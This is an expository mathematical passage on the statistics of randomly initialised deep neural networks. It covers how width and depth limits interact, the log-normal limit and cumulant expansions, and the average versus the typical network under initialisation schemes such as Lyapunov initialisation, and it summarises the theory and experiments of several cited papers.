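As the width goes to infinity with the depth fixed, every combinatorial factor $c_{2m}(n)$ approaches 1, so all the moments approach their Gaussian values. Roberts and Yaida conclude that such networks "are not really deep after all", because in this limit the output has the same distribution as that of a one-layer network with weight variance $C_W^L$.

Suppose the depth goes to infinity while the width stays fixed. Each layer multiplies $G_{2m}$ by the same number, $c_{2m}(n)C_W^m$, and $c_{2m}(n)$ is greater than 1 for every moment above the second. So even at $C_W=1$, where the second moment is constant, the higher moments grow exponentially with depth. At width 100, the fourth moment doubles about every 35 layers and the sixth about every 12. Roberts and Yaida call this behaviour chaotic because the output varies wildly from one draw of the weights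 to the next, and they describe the resulting networks as "entirely unusable".

The two limits therefore do not commute, meaning that the result depends on which we take first. The table gives the fourth moment of an output neuron relative to that of a Gaussian with the same variance. It starts from depth 10 and width 100 and increases the width, the depth or both.

| Increase in size | Width only | Depth only | Width and depth together |
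|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.195 | 1.195 | 1.195 |
| 10 times | 1.018 | 7.1 | 1.219 |
| 100 times | 1.002 | $3.9\times10^8$ | 1.221 |
| limit | 1 | infinite | $e^{0.2}\approx1.221$ |

The order of the limits also matters for the distribution itself. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, consider the logarithm of the ratio between the layer's mean square and the input's. At fixed depth and infinite width, every term in its sum vanishes, so the logarithm goes to 0. At fixed width and infinite depth, it goes to minus infinity, because each layer adds an independent term with the same negative mean. (The paper prints plus infinity here, but its own formula for the growth rate gives a negative number.)

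Mathematicians have mostly studied the large-width and large-depth limits separately. Products of a fixed number of very large matrices belong to random matrix theory, while long products of fixed-size matrices describe the long-run behaviour of random dynamical systems. Bahri and colleagues say that the case where width and depth are both large is relatively poorly understood, even for products of random matrices.

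### The log-normal limit

To let both numbers grow, fix $r$ and the order $2m$ of the moment, and expand the combinatorial factor for large width:

$$c_{2m}(n)=\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\Big(1+\frac{2k}{n}\Big)=1+\frac{m(m-1)}{n}+O\Big(\frac1{n^2}\Big).$$

The coefficient is $m(m-1)$ because $2+4+\dots+(2m-2)=m(m-1)$. Multiplying about $L=rn$ such factors gives an exponential, and Roberts and Yaida obtain

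$$G_{2m}^{(L)}\to e^{m(m-1)r}\,\big(G_2^{(L)}\big)^m .$$

At $r=0$ the formula gives the Gaussian value. As $r$ grows, every moment above the second diverges relative to its Gaussian value.

The coefficient $m(m-1)$ also has a simple interpretation, which Hanin and Nica use in their proof. A moment of order $2m$ depends on the $m$-th power of the previous layer's mean square, and multiplying out this power is like choosing $m$ neurons at random from $n$. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of choices, and the two choices in a pair coincide with probability $1/n$. When they do, the contribution is about three times as large, because a Gaussian's fourth moment is three times its squared variance. Each pair therefore adds $2/n$ on average, for a total of $m(m-1)/n$.

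These are the moments of a Gaussian multiplied by a log-normal factor. If $Y$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb E[e^{mY}]=e^{m\mu+m^2\sigma^2/2}$. Setting the exponent equal to $m(m-1)r=m^2r-mr$ for every $m$ gives $\mu=-r$ and $\sigma^2=2r$. So at $C_W=1$ and for an input of mean square 1, the moments are those of

$$z^{(L)}=g\,e^{Y/2},\qquad Y\sim\mathcal N(-r,\,2r),$$

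where $g$ is a standard Gaussian independent of $Y$. The average of $e^Y$ is exactly 1, as it must be for the second moment to stay constant. Any other weight variance adds $L\ln C_W$ to the mean of $Y$ without changing its variance.

Matching moments does not prove that the output converges to this distribution, and Noci and colleagues left convergence unproven for ReLU networks. For a linear network with Gaussian weights, the sum of logarithms can be used to prove it. As the network grows, the sum contains more independent terms, each smaller, with total mean $-r$ and total variance $2r$. By the central limit theorem, the logarithm of the layer's mean square then converges to $\mathcal N(-r,2r)$.

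The limit is already accurate in the running example. The exact logarithm for layer 10 has mean $-0.1003$ and variance 0.2020, compared with $-0.1$ and 0.2 in the limit. Its distribution is slightly skewed towards small values, but this changes the probability of falling below any given threshold by only about 0.003. In about two thirds of such networks, the layer's mean square is between 0.6 and 1.4 times the input's. At $r=1$, the corresponding range is 0.09 to 1.5.

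Hanin and Nica proved the log-normal limit without assuming Gaussian weights. Their theorem applies to a single fixed input. It requires independent weights from one distribution, scaled to have the usual mean and variance. The distribution must be symmetric about zero and have finite moments of every order, and no single value may have positive probability. For a linear network with $C_W=1$, the logarithm is then approximately Gaussian with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta$, where

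$$\beta=2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac1{n_\ell}+\frac{\mu_4-3}{n_1}\sum_j u_j^4 .$$

Here $\mu_4$ is the fourth moment of a weight rescaled to variance 1, and $u$ is the input rescaled to length 1. For Gaussian weights $\mu_4=3$, so the second term vanishes and $\beta=2r$. For uniform weights $\mu_4=1.8$. With 100 neurons in the first layer, the second term is then about $-0.0001$ if the input has 100 equal components, and $-0.012$ if only one component is nonzero. For comparison, the first term is 0.2 in the running example.

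The shape of the weight distribution matters mainly in the first layer because later layers receive a signal spread over many neurons. Each neuron's value in those layers is a sum of many independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of the weights. The log-normal limit is therefore the same for every weight distribution the theorem allows.

The theorem also bounds the error. At a fixed $r$ with equal widths, the largest difference between the two cumulative distribution functions is at most of order $n^{-1/5}$. Since $100^{-1/5}$ is about 0.4, this bound alone provides little assurance of accuracy at width 100. The exact chi-squared formula, which requires Gaussian weights, gives the much smaller error in the running example.

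### Where the limit formula fails

The limit holds for each moment separately, not for all of them at once. Roberts and Yaida note that in any finite network, however large, the exponential formula fails for moments of high enough order. The derivation replaces $1+2k/n$ by $e^{2k/n}$, which is always larger and becomes a poor approximation once $k$ is comparable to $n$. The small errors also multiply across layers. To leading order, the exponent $m(m-1)r$ is too large by

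$$\frac{m(m-1)(2m-1)}{3n}\,r,$$

so the formula needs $m$ to be small compared with $(n/r)^{1/3}$. In the running example, $(n/r)^{1/3}$ is about 10, which corresponds to the twentieth moment. The table gives the moments of one neuron in layer 10 relative to a Gaussian of the same variance, with $r=0.09$ in the limit formula.

| Order of the moment | Exact | Limit formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.195 | 1.197 |
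| 6 | 1.70 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 5.74 | 6.05 |
| 20 | 2,060 | 3,290 |
| 200 | about $10^{251}$ | about $10^{387}$ |

Hanin and Nica's theorem has a similar restriction. It gives the $k$-th moment of the layer's mean square only when $k(k-1)/2$ is smaller than the narrowest width. If the narrowest width is 100, $k$ can be at most 14, which corresponds to moments up to order 28 for one neuron.

The same mismatch appears in the probability that $|z|$ exceeds a large value $\rho$. In the log-normal limit, this probability decays roughly like $\exp(-(\ln\rho)^2/r)$. For large enough $\rho$, this is much slower than the finite network's $\exp(-c\rho^{2/L})$. The log-normal formula is therefore reliable for the bulk of the distribution and for moderately large outputs, but overstates the probability of the most extreme outputs.

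### Small ratios and the order of the cumulants

When $r$ is small, the exponentials in the limit formula can be expanded in powers of $r$. At $C_W=1$ and $G_2=1$, the factors in the fourth and sixth cumulants are

$$G_4-G_2^2=e^{2r}-1=2r+O(r^2),$$

$$G_6-3G_4G_2+2G_2^3=e^{6r}-3e^{2r}+2=12r^2+O(r^3).$$

In the sixth cumulant, the $r$ terms cancel because $6r-3\times2r=0$, and the $r^2$ terms sum to $18r^2-6r^2=12r^2$. The same calculation for the eighth cumulant gives $128r^3$. Each further even order adds a power of $r$, and Roberts and Yaida conclude that for small $r$ one can drop all cumulants beyond a chosen order.

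The coefficients grow quickly, however, so the cumulants decrease with order only when $r$ is quite small. At $r=0.01$, the factors for the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants are 0.020, 0.0012 and 0.00013. At $r=0.1$ they are 0.22, 0.16 and 0.21, so they do not decrease steadily.

The bulk of the distribution is less sensitive to the high cumulants. In the log-normal limit, a neuron's probability density at zero is $e^{3r/4}$ times the Gaussian value. At $r=0.1$ this factor is 1.078, and its first-order approximation, $1+3r/4$, is 1.075. A first-order approximation can thus work well for typical values even when it misses most of a high cumulant.

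At fixed depth, $r$ is proportional to $1/n$, so powers of $r$ become powers of $1/n$. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* proves this fixed-depth scaling for a much larger class of networks. The cumulant of order $2k$ is at most of order $n^{1-k}$, and every odd cumulant is zero. The theorem also applies to several inputs and to derivatives of the output with respect to the input. It requires Gaussian weights and biases and an activation function with a derivative of some order that grows no faster than a polynomial. If the activation function is not smooth, the covariances in the infinite-width limit must also satisfy a non-degeneracy condition.

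For a linear network, the exponent arises because the cumulant of order $2k$ is proportional to the $k$-th cumulant of the random variance $S$, an average over the previous layer's neurons. If these neurons were independent, the $k$-th cumulant of $S$ would be of order $n^{1-k}$. They are not independent beyond the first layer, but at fixed depth the dependence is too weak to change the order.

The theorem's constants depend on the number of layers. In the linear case, the formulas above show that the $2k$-th cumulant grows like $L^{k-1}$ as the depth increases, which cancels the decrease with width when $L$ is proportional to $n$. Terms with a high power of $1/n$ can therefore be non-negligible in a deep network.

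This also limits what we can conclude from the rates at which simpler distributions approximate the network. At fixed depth, the error of the Gaussian approximation is of order $1/n$, a rate that earlier work established and showed cannot be improved. Nica and Ortmann's fourth-cumulant correction reduces the error to order $1/n^2$, and they add that including more cumulants would improve the rate by further powers of $1/n$. But once depth is comparable to width, all these corrections are of the same order, and no finite number of cumulants is adequate.

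For one neuron of a linear network, we can estimate the error of the Gaussian approximation from the fourth-cumulant correction. When $r$ is small, the largest error in the probability of any event is about $0.35r$, which is about 3 percentage points in the running example.

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, bounds the distance between a network's output and its Gaussian limit in terms of depth $L$ and width $n$. For a linear network with Gaussian weights and suitable variances, this distance is at most of order $L/n$, so the output becomes Gaussian whenever depth grows more slowly than width, for example as $\sqrt n$. For general weight distributions and activation functions, the bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$ at fixed depth and guarantees convergence only if depth grows no faster than $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$, which is about 2.7 when $n$ is a million. Celli attributes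 this much stricter condition to the generality of the method, and it is not needed in the linear case.

### ReLU networks accumulate variation faster

The ratio remains useful in a ReLU network, but each layer contributes more variation, as the fourth-moment factor of $1+5/n$ indicates. Hanin and Nica's theorem includes this case by letting each neuron be active with probability $p$ and rescaling the weights to compensate. For Gaussian weights it gives

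$$\beta=\Big(\frac3p-1\Big)\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac1{n_\ell}.$$

The linear network has $p=1$ and the ReLU network has $p=1/2$, so the factor in front of the sum rises from 2 to 5. The logarithm of the mean square is still approximately Gaussian, now with mean $-5r/2$ and variance $5r$. For a fixed input, the mean square in a ReLU network with 20 layers of 100 neurons therefore varies about as much between draws of the weights as it does in a linear network with 50 layers of the same width.

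For a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a slope $a$, the formula in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* gives a log-variance at the critical weight variance of

$$\Big(\frac{6(1+a^4)}{(1+a^2)^2}-1\Big)r .$$

This equals $5r$ for $a=0$, $4.9r$ for $a=0.1$, $3.1r$ for $a=0.5$ and $2r$ for $a=1$, which makes the activation function the identity. The variation at a given $r$ therefore depends on the activation function, but the limiting distribution is log-normal for the whole family.

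The evidence is less complete for tanh and similar activation functions. In the same paper, Boris Hanin shows that the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants, relative to the appropriate power of the variance, grow like $r$, $r^2$ and $r^3$ to leading order. He conjectures that every activation function with critical weight and bias variances has a limiting distribution that depends only on $r$ and the activation function. The proven results for tanh cover only these low cumulants, so they do not establish the limit or its shape.

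### Scaled residual branches remove the dependence on depth

A residual network adds each layer's output to its input instead of passing on the output alone. In a linear residual network of constant width $n$, with branches scaled by $1/\sqrt L$, the signal $Y_\ell$ follows

$$Y_\ell=Y_{\ell-1}+\frac1{\sqrt L}W_\ell Y_{\ell-1},$$

where $L$ now counts the residual layers and each weight has variance $1/n$. Let $u$ be the incoming signal rescaled to length 1. The layer multiplies the squared length by

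$$\Big|u+\frac{W_\ell u}{\sqrt L}\Big|^2=1+\frac{2}{\sqrt L}\,u\cdot W_\ell u+\frac{|W_\ell u|^2}{L}.$$

The product $u\cdot W_\ell u$ is Gaussian with variance $1/n$, so the middle term has variance $4/(Ln)$. Over $L$ layers these variances add up to $4/n$, which does not depend on depth. The last term has mean $1/L$ and varies much less. It makes the average squared length grow by a factor of $(1+1/L)^L$, which never exceeds $e\approx2.72$.

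In a residual network of width 100 with Gaussian input and output layers, the fourth moment of the output is 1.056 times the Gaussian value with 10 residual layers. It rises only to 1.062 times that value as the depth goes to infinity, whereas the plain linear network's fourth moment diverges. If the width also goes to infinity, the residual network's fourth moment approaches the Gaussian value whichever limit we take first.

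This is possible because the branches are scaled by $1/\sqrt L$, not merely because the input is added. Without that factor, each layer doubles the mean square on average and multiplies the relative fourth moment by $1+3/(2n)$, so the variation again accumulates in proportion to $L/n$, only somewhat more slowly than in a plain linear network.

Hayou and Yang proved that the width and depth limits commute at the start of training in residual networks with scaled branches. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) extends this result to a fixed number of gradient-descent steps. This is harder because the first step makes each layer's weights depend on the initial weights of all the others, so averaging layer by layer no longer works.

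Zhang and Hayou train the residual weights on one input and one target, keeping the first and last layers fixed. They divide the output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so it starts near zero in a wide network. With gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, the output after any fixed number of steps converges to a value that does not depend on the random weights. The root-mean-square distance from this value is at most a constant times $n^{-1/2}+L^{-1/2}$, however width and depth grow relative to each other. Zhang and Hayou say that the result extends to any finite training set.

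Without clipping, the limits commute only in a weaker sense. After one step, the output converges in probability to $e\,\eta\,q_0\,y_*$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $q_0$ the mean square of the input and $y_*$ the target. This means that networks with outputs far from this value become increasingly rare. But at every fixed width, the mean square of the output after one step diverges as the depth goes to infinity, because the first update has no upper bound and a few networks with very large updates dominate the average.

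The results with and without clipping both apply when the number of training steps stays fixed as the network grows. If larger networks need more steps to reach a small error, the results do not show that the limits still commute when networks are trained to that error.

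## The average network and the typical network

A few extreme networks can dominate an average over random weights, as they do in Zhang and Hayou's residual networks after one step of unclipped training. In a plain linear network, they do so even before training starts. At $C_W=1$, the mean square of the signal, averaged over networks, is the same at every layer, but most networks shrink the signal.

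### A product of 1.1s and 0.9s

*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives an example in which each layer multiplies a signal by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the signal averaged over networks stays the same at every depth. But $1.1\times0.9=0.99$, so a network with equal numbers of the two factors loses 1 per cent of its signal for every two layers.

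After 100 layers such a network has 61 per cent of its signal left, and the signal is below its starting value in about 69 per cent of all networks. After 1,000 layers it has less than 1 per cent left, and the signal is below its starting value in 95 per cent of networks. The average is still 1 because a few networks have many more factors of 1.1 than of 0.9. A network with 550 factors of 1.1 and 450 of 0.9 multiplies its signal by 150. Fewer than one network in a thousand has 550 or more factors of 1.1, but these networks account for half of the average.

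The logarithm of the product is a sum of many independent terms, which is usually close to its average. The typical value, defined as the exponential of the average logarithm, is therefore close to the median over networks. In this example, the average logarithm per layer is $\tfrac12\ln0.99\approx-0.005$, while the logarithm of the average factor is zero.

### The average logarithm of one linear layer

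A linear layer of width $n$ multiplies the mean square of the signal by $C_WQ/n$, where $Q$ is the layer's chi-squared variable. The average of $\ln Q$ follows from the earlier formula for the moments of $Q$, which also holds for powers that are not whole numbers:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q^s]=2^s\,\frac{\Gamma(n/2+s)}{\Gamma(n/2)} .$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $s$ and set $s=0$. The left side becomes $\mathbb{E}[\ln Q]$. The right side becomes $\ln2+\psi(n/2)$, where the digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. The average change per layer in the logarithm of the mean square is therefore

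$$\mu=\ln C_W+\psi\Big(\frac n2\Big)+\ln\frac2n .$$

For large $x$, $\psi(x)$ is close to $\ln x-1/(2x)$, which gives the earlier approximation of $-1/n$ at $C_W=1$. The table gives exact values at $C_W=1$, and its last column gives the weight variance at which $\mu$ is zero.

| Width | $\mu$ at $C_W=1$ | Typical factor per layer | $C_W$ for $\mu=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.270 | 0.281 | 3.56 |
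| 2 | −0.577 | 0.561 | 1.78 |
| 10 | −0.103 | 0.902 | 1.109 |
| 64 | −0.0157 | 0.984 | 1.016 |
| 100 | −0.0100 | 0.990 | 1.010 |

For networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons, $C_W=1$ and an input of mean square 1, the mean square of the last layer averages 1 over random initialisations, but its typical value is $e^{-96\times0.0157}\approx0.22$. About 81 per cent of these networks shrink the signal, and the middle half end with a mean square between 0.07 and 0.72. The roughly 4 per cent of networks with the largest values account for half of the average.

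Since $\mu$ is negative at $C_W=1$, the signal in almost every network decays exponentially to zero as depth increases at fixed width, even though the average never changes.

The mean square is proportional to the square of the signal's length, so the logarithm of the length changes by $\mu/2$ per layer on average. A product of random $n\times n$ matrices has $n$ Lyapunov exponents, and this rate is the largest of them, because a single input grows at the rate of the largest. Lyapunov exponents are usually hard to calculate, because the growth in each layer depends on the direction of the vector that enters it. For a Gaussian matrix, the growth has the same distribution in every direction, so this exponent can be calculated from a single layer.

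### A different critical variance for every moment

Setting $\mu=0$ gives the weight variance that preserves the typical signal:

$$C_W=\frac n2\,e^{-\psi(n/2)}\approx1+\frac1n .$$

At width 64 this is 1.0158. It holds the typical mean square at 1, but over 96 layers the average grows to $1.0158^{96}\approx4.5$.

Both this value and $C_W=1$ belong to one family. A layer multiplies the $s$-th moment of the signal's length by $(C_W/n)^{s/2}\,\mathbb{E}[Q^{s/2}]$. Setting this factor to 1 gives

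$$C_W=\frac n2\left[\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n+s)/2)}\right]^{2/s}\approx1+\frac{2-s}{2n} .$$

Gürbüzbalaban and Hu (2020), in *Fractional moment-preserving initialization schemes for training deep neural networks*, state this result for $s$ between 0 and 2, but the calculation works for any positive $s$. It gives exactly 1 at $s=2$, and as $s$ approaches 0 it gives the variance that preserves the typical signal. For an even moment of order $2m$ it gives about $1-(m-1)/n$, consistent with the values of 0.990 and 0.981 found earlier for the fourth and sixth moments of one neuron at width 100.

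The next table applies five members of the family to the network with 96 layers of 64 neurons.

| Preserved quantity | $C_W$ | Typical mean square after 96 layers | Average mean square after 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length ($s\to0$) | 1.0158 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Average length ($s=1$) | 1.0078 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Second moment | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Fourth moment | 0.985 | 0.051 | 0.23 |
| Sixth moment | 0.970 | 0.012 | 0.054 |

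Gürbüzbalaban and Hu prove that the variance required to preserve the moment of order $s$ falls strictly as $s$ rises. No variance can therefore preserve two different moments at once, as found earlier for the second and fourth. Weights that preserve one moment make every higher moment grow exponentially with depth and every lower one decay.

Given these values, Roberts and Yaida's claim that tuning $C_W$ to 1 is enough is exactly right for the average square but wrong for the typical network by a factor of about $e^{-L/n}$. That is a loss of 10 per cent when depth is a tenth of the width, and of half when depth is about 0.7 times the width. The error hardly matters when depth is small compared with width, which is the only range where Roberts and Yaida regard networks as usable. Beyond that range, $C_W=1$ is no longer the natural choice for someone who trains one network, because that network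 will probably be typical.

Gürbüzbalaban and Hu add fresh Gaussian noise to every layer of a linear network, which has the same effect as random biases. When the weight variance is between 1 and the value that preserves the typical signal, the layer values approach a limiting distribution with infinite variance as depth increases. The average square therefore grows without bound, while the signal in a typical network stays finite.

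### Earlier derivations

Mathematicians knew the digamma formula long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Caesar credits it to Cohen and Newman's *The stability of large random matrices and their products* (1984) and Newman's *The distribution of Lyapunov exponents* (1986). Gürbüzbalaban and Hu adapted Cohen and Newman's techniques to networks with ReLU and related activation functions.

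Sussillo and Abbott (2014), in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks*, reached the large-width version from the opposite end of the network. They followed the gradient as it passes backwards through the layers. In a linear network it meets the transposes of the same Gaussian matrices, so its length has the same statistics as a forward signal's. They described the logarithm of its squared length as a random walk with one step per layer, and chose the scale of the weights so that the average step is zero. Their rule multiplies weights of variance $1/n$ by $e^{1/(2n)}$, which means $C_W=e^{1/n}\approx1+1/n$. In simulations with 500 layers of 100 neurons, this kept the average logarithm close to zero. (The step variance they give, $1/(2n)$, is the one for the length, not the squared length.)

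They used logarithms so that the rare networks with huge gradients would not determine the scale. They wanted most training runs to make progress and were willing to accept an occasional failure.

But their training experiments provide little evidence about the $1/n$ correction. For ReLU networks on MNIST, weight scales between 1.4 and 1.55 gave the lowest training errors. At a width of 88, the correction raises the recommended scale only from 1.414 to 1.434, and both values lie in that range. They also trained tanh networks with 1,000 layers of 249 neurons, and the best made only about 50 mistakes on the training images. But those networks used a scale of 1.05, far above the 1.002 given by the linear formula.

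Gürbüzbalaban and Hu tested ReLU networks with 20 layers of 64 neurons, also on MNIST. They raised $C_W$ from 2 to 2.047, which preserves the moment of order about 0.8 instead of the second moment. This raises the typical mean square after 20 layers from roughly 0.46 to 0.73 of its starting value, according to the corresponding ReLU formula. Accuracy averaged over 20 runs was clearly higher early in training.

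### Lyapunov initialisation in very narrow networks

Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, extend the theory to leaky ReLU networks, which include the linear network as the case of slope 1. They prove two limit theorems for fixed width and increasing depth. The logarithm of the signal's length, divided by the number of layers, converges to a Lyapunov exponent in almost every network (a law of large numbers). The logarithm's deviation from its expected growth is approximately Gaussian, with a standard deviation proportional to the square root of depth (a central limit theorem).

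For linear networks, results of this kind go back to Furstenberg and Kesten in the 1960s. The nonlinear version holds for many weight distributions, including Gaussian weights and uniform weights on an interval around zero, but it fails if all the weights are positive. It also fails for the plain ReLU, because the signal can become exactly zero.

Kogler and colleagues then choose the weight variance that makes the exponent zero, a method they call Lyapunov initialisation. For a linear network, this is the typical-preserving variance above. They tested the method on MNIST using a network with 100 layers of 10 neurons and a leaky ReLU of slope 0.1, where the correction is very large. With He initialisation, this network has a Lyapunov exponent of −0.145, so its 100 layers shrink a typical signal to about half a millionth of its original length. Lyapunov initialisation raises $C_W$ from 1.98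 to 2.64.

They ran each method with 100 random seeds after tuning its learning rate and weight decay. Runs tended either to fail completely or to exceed 85 per cent accuracy, and many more succeeded with Lyapunov initialisation than with the older rules.

A second experiment used 60 layers of two neurons each to learn the polynomial $x^5+x^2-x$ between −1.5 and 1.5. A network that always outputs zero has a squared error of about 3.19. The table gives the median training loss over the best 80 of 100 seeds.

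| Starting weights | Loss after 500 steps | Loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Glorot and Bengio | 3.27 | 3.34 |
| He | 3.22 | 3.18 |
| Orthogonal, standard scale | 3.20 | 0.60 |
| Lyapunov, Gaussian | 3.01 | 0.63 |
| Lyapunov, orthogonal | 2.57 | 0.35 |

With the first two rules, the median network learned nothing. With Lyapunov initialisation and Gaussian weights it did learn, but ended no better than with orthogonal weights at their standard scale. Leaving out the worst 20 seeds probably makes the Lyapunov methods look better than they are, because the seeds removed include those with enormous starting outputs. The average test losses are also closer together, at 0.83 for Lyapunov Gaussian weights and 1.20 for He initialisation. Still, the experiments show that when depth is at least ten times the width, the difference between the average and the typical network can decide whether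 a network trains at all.

### The correction in wider tanh networks

Caesar's own work concerns the distance between two nearby inputs. In a linear network, this distance grows or shrinks exactly as a single input does, because the difference between two inputs passes through the same matrices. In a nonlinear network, it follows a separate law. At infinite width there is a line of weight and bias variances, called the edge of chaos, on which a small distance neither grows nor shrinks with depth. In earlier calculations of the finite-width correction this line did not move, but in earlier simulations it moved to larger weights.

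Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance as a random walk whose average step is $\ln\chi_1+a_1/n$, where $\chi_1$ is the growth factor at infinite width and $a_1$ depends on the activation function. A linear network has $\chi_1=C_W$ and $a_1=-1$, which recovers the single-input formula. For a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05, $a_1$ is about −1.68, and the weight variance must rise by about $8/n$ to preserve the typical distance. This increase is much larger than in a linear network because larger weights also push more neurons into the flat parts of tanh, which offsets much of the growth in distance.

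The average distance, by contrast, stays constant at a weight variance slightly below the infinite-width line. This difference explains why the calculations, which averaged over networks, conflicted with the simulations, which followed individual ones. Gradients show the same difference between the average and the typical network. In tanh networks of width 64 on the infinite-width line, Caesar measured the ratio of the squared gradient 96 layers below the output to its value at the output. The median ratio was 0.076 and the mean was 1.6. With the corrected weight variance, the median rose to 0.83.

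Caesar also trained 100 networks of width 64 for each rule on MNIST for two epochs (two passes through the training images). The tanh and ReLU networks in the table had no normalisation or residual connections. The typical-preserving rule sets $C_W$ to 1.0158 for tanh, the same value as for the linear network, and to 2.082 for ReLU. The last column gives the number of networks that reached 85 per cent accuracy on the training images.

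| Network and starting weights | Test accuracy, 32 layers | Test accuracy, 96 layers | Reached 85 per cent, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, LeCun ($C_W=1$) | 0.944 | 0.713 | 10 |
| tanh, typical-preserving | 0.945 | 0.744 | 18 |
| tanh, infinite-width edge of chaos | 0.951 | 0.893 | 88 |
| tanh, corrected edge of chaos | 0.952 | 0.903 | 91 |
| ReLU, He ($C_W=2$) | 0.910 | 0.491 | 0 |
| ReLU, typical-preserving | 0.920 | 0.480 | 0 |

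At 96 layers, the typical-preserving variance beat LeCun's rule by 0.031, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.028, so chance could explain it. The comparison is also a poor test of the linear theory because the networks use tanh, which shrinks every signal. At $C_W=1$ without biases, the mean square falls to about 0.005 after 96 layers even at infinite width, and raising the weight variance by 1.6 per cent does little to change that.

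The large improvement in the tanh rows comes from stronger weights and a first layer scaled to match them. Moving from the infinite-width line to the corrected one adds only 0.010, again within the error. In a larger comparison at 32 layers, with 1,000 networks for each rule, the correction left the final accuracy unchanged, but networks using it reached 85 per cent in about 4 per cent fewer steps.

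The clearest evidence that the correction can help at this width comes from ReLU networks, which lose signal 2.5 times as fast as linear ones. At 32 layers, the typical-preserving variance raised their accuracy by 0.010, about ten times the standard error. It did not help at 96 layers, and no ReLU network reached 85 per cent with either rule.

### The spread that remains

Even with the best weight variance, networks of the same size differ greatly. As in the log-normal limit, changing $C_W$ shifts the logarithm of the mean square by the same amount in every network, so the variance of this logarithm across networks does not change. That variance is exactly $L\,\psi'(n/2)$, where $\psi'$ is the derivative of the digamma function.

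In the network with 96 layers of 64 neurons, the logarithm of the mean square has a standard deviation of 1.75. At $C_W=1$, about 22 per cent of networks keep the mean square within a factor of two of the input's. The typical-preserving variance centres the distribution on the input's value and raises this share to 31 per cent, about the most that any choice of $C_W$ can achieve. Making the layers ten times wider as well raises it to 79 per cent.

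Kogler and colleagues suggest drawing several networks before training and keeping the one whose average output length is closest to 1. The standard deviation of the logarithm of this length grows like $\sqrt L$, so the chance that any one network has a length near 1 falls like $1/\sqrt L$, and roughly $\sqrt L$ candidates are enough. For a single input to the example network, the chance that at least one of ten candidates has an output length between 0.5 and 2 is more than 97 per cent.

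In the polynomial experiment, this selection reduced the final loss from 0.63 to 0.22 for Gaussian weights and from 0.35 to 0.10 for orthogonal ones. On MNIST it helped during the first few epochs, but unselected networks did better later.

With many inputs, selection can remove only part of the spread. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks with 200 layers of 64 neurons. About 40 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the squared distance was common to all pairs in a network, and the rest came from differences between pairs in the same network.

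## Several inputs: overlaps, angles and singular values

A network applies the same random weights to every input, so its effects on different inputs are not independent. At $C_W=1$ the average overlap of two inputs stays constant from layer to layer, but the overlap in a single network varies around that average, and the angle between the two signals changes. We can calculate both effects exactly for a linear network with Gaussian weights and no biases. These calculations also lead to the singular values of the weight product, which describe how a network acts on all its inputs at once.

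### The overlap matrix and the Wishart distribution

Label the inputs $a=1,\dots,m$ and let $z_{ia}^{(\ell)}$ be the value of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ on input $a$. The overlaps in one network form an $m\times m$ matrix,

$$\Phi^{(\ell)}_{ab}=\frac1{n_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{n_\ell}z_{ia}^{(\ell)}z_{ib}^{(\ell)} .$$

The diagonal entries of $\Phi^{(\ell)}$ are the mean squares of the signals. The angle $\theta$ between the signals of inputs 1 and 2 satisfies $\cos\theta=\Phi_{12}/\sqrt{\Phi_{11}\Phi_{22}}$. The average of $\Phi^{(\ell)}_{ab}$ over networks is $C_W^\ell K_{ab}$, where $K_{ab}$ is the overlap of inputs $a$ and $b$.

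Now fix layer $\ell$ and look at one neuron of the next layer. It has one value for each input, and all $m$ values come from the same weights. They are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix $C_W\Phi^{(\ell)}$, and different neurons give independent lists of values. If we write the list for neuron $i$ as a column vector $g_i$, the next overlap matrix is

$$\Phi^{(\ell+1)}=\frac1{n_{\ell+1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\ell+1}}g_ig_i^{T},\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\,C_W\Phi^{(\ell)}\big).$$

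A sum of this kind over $n$ independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero and the same covariance matrix has a Wishart distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. With one input, the sum is a chi-squared variable times a constant.

Each overlap matrix is therefore a Wishart draw, divided by the width, that depends on earlier layers only through the previous overlap matrix. Simulating three inputs in a network of any width requires tracking only a $3\times3$ matrix.

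Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit* that, because the network is linear, combining the inputs before they pass through it has the same effect as combining the resulting signals in the same way. The results for perpendicular inputs of equal length therefore determine those for any other set of linearly independent inputs.

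### The exact fourth cumulant for several inputs

For a single input, the variance of the random variance $S$ determined the fourth cumulant. With several inputs, the covariances between entries of $\Phi$ take its place. Let every hidden layer have width $n$ and set $C_W=1$. For four inputs $a,b,c,d$, which need not be different, define

$$C^{(\ell)}_{ab;cd}=n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\Phi^{(\ell)}_{ab},\Phi^{(\ell)}_{cd}\big].$$

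Dividing by $n$ gives the fourth cumulant of one layer-$(\ell+1)$ neuron's values on inputs $a$ and $b$ and another neuron's values, in the same layer, on $c$ and $d$.

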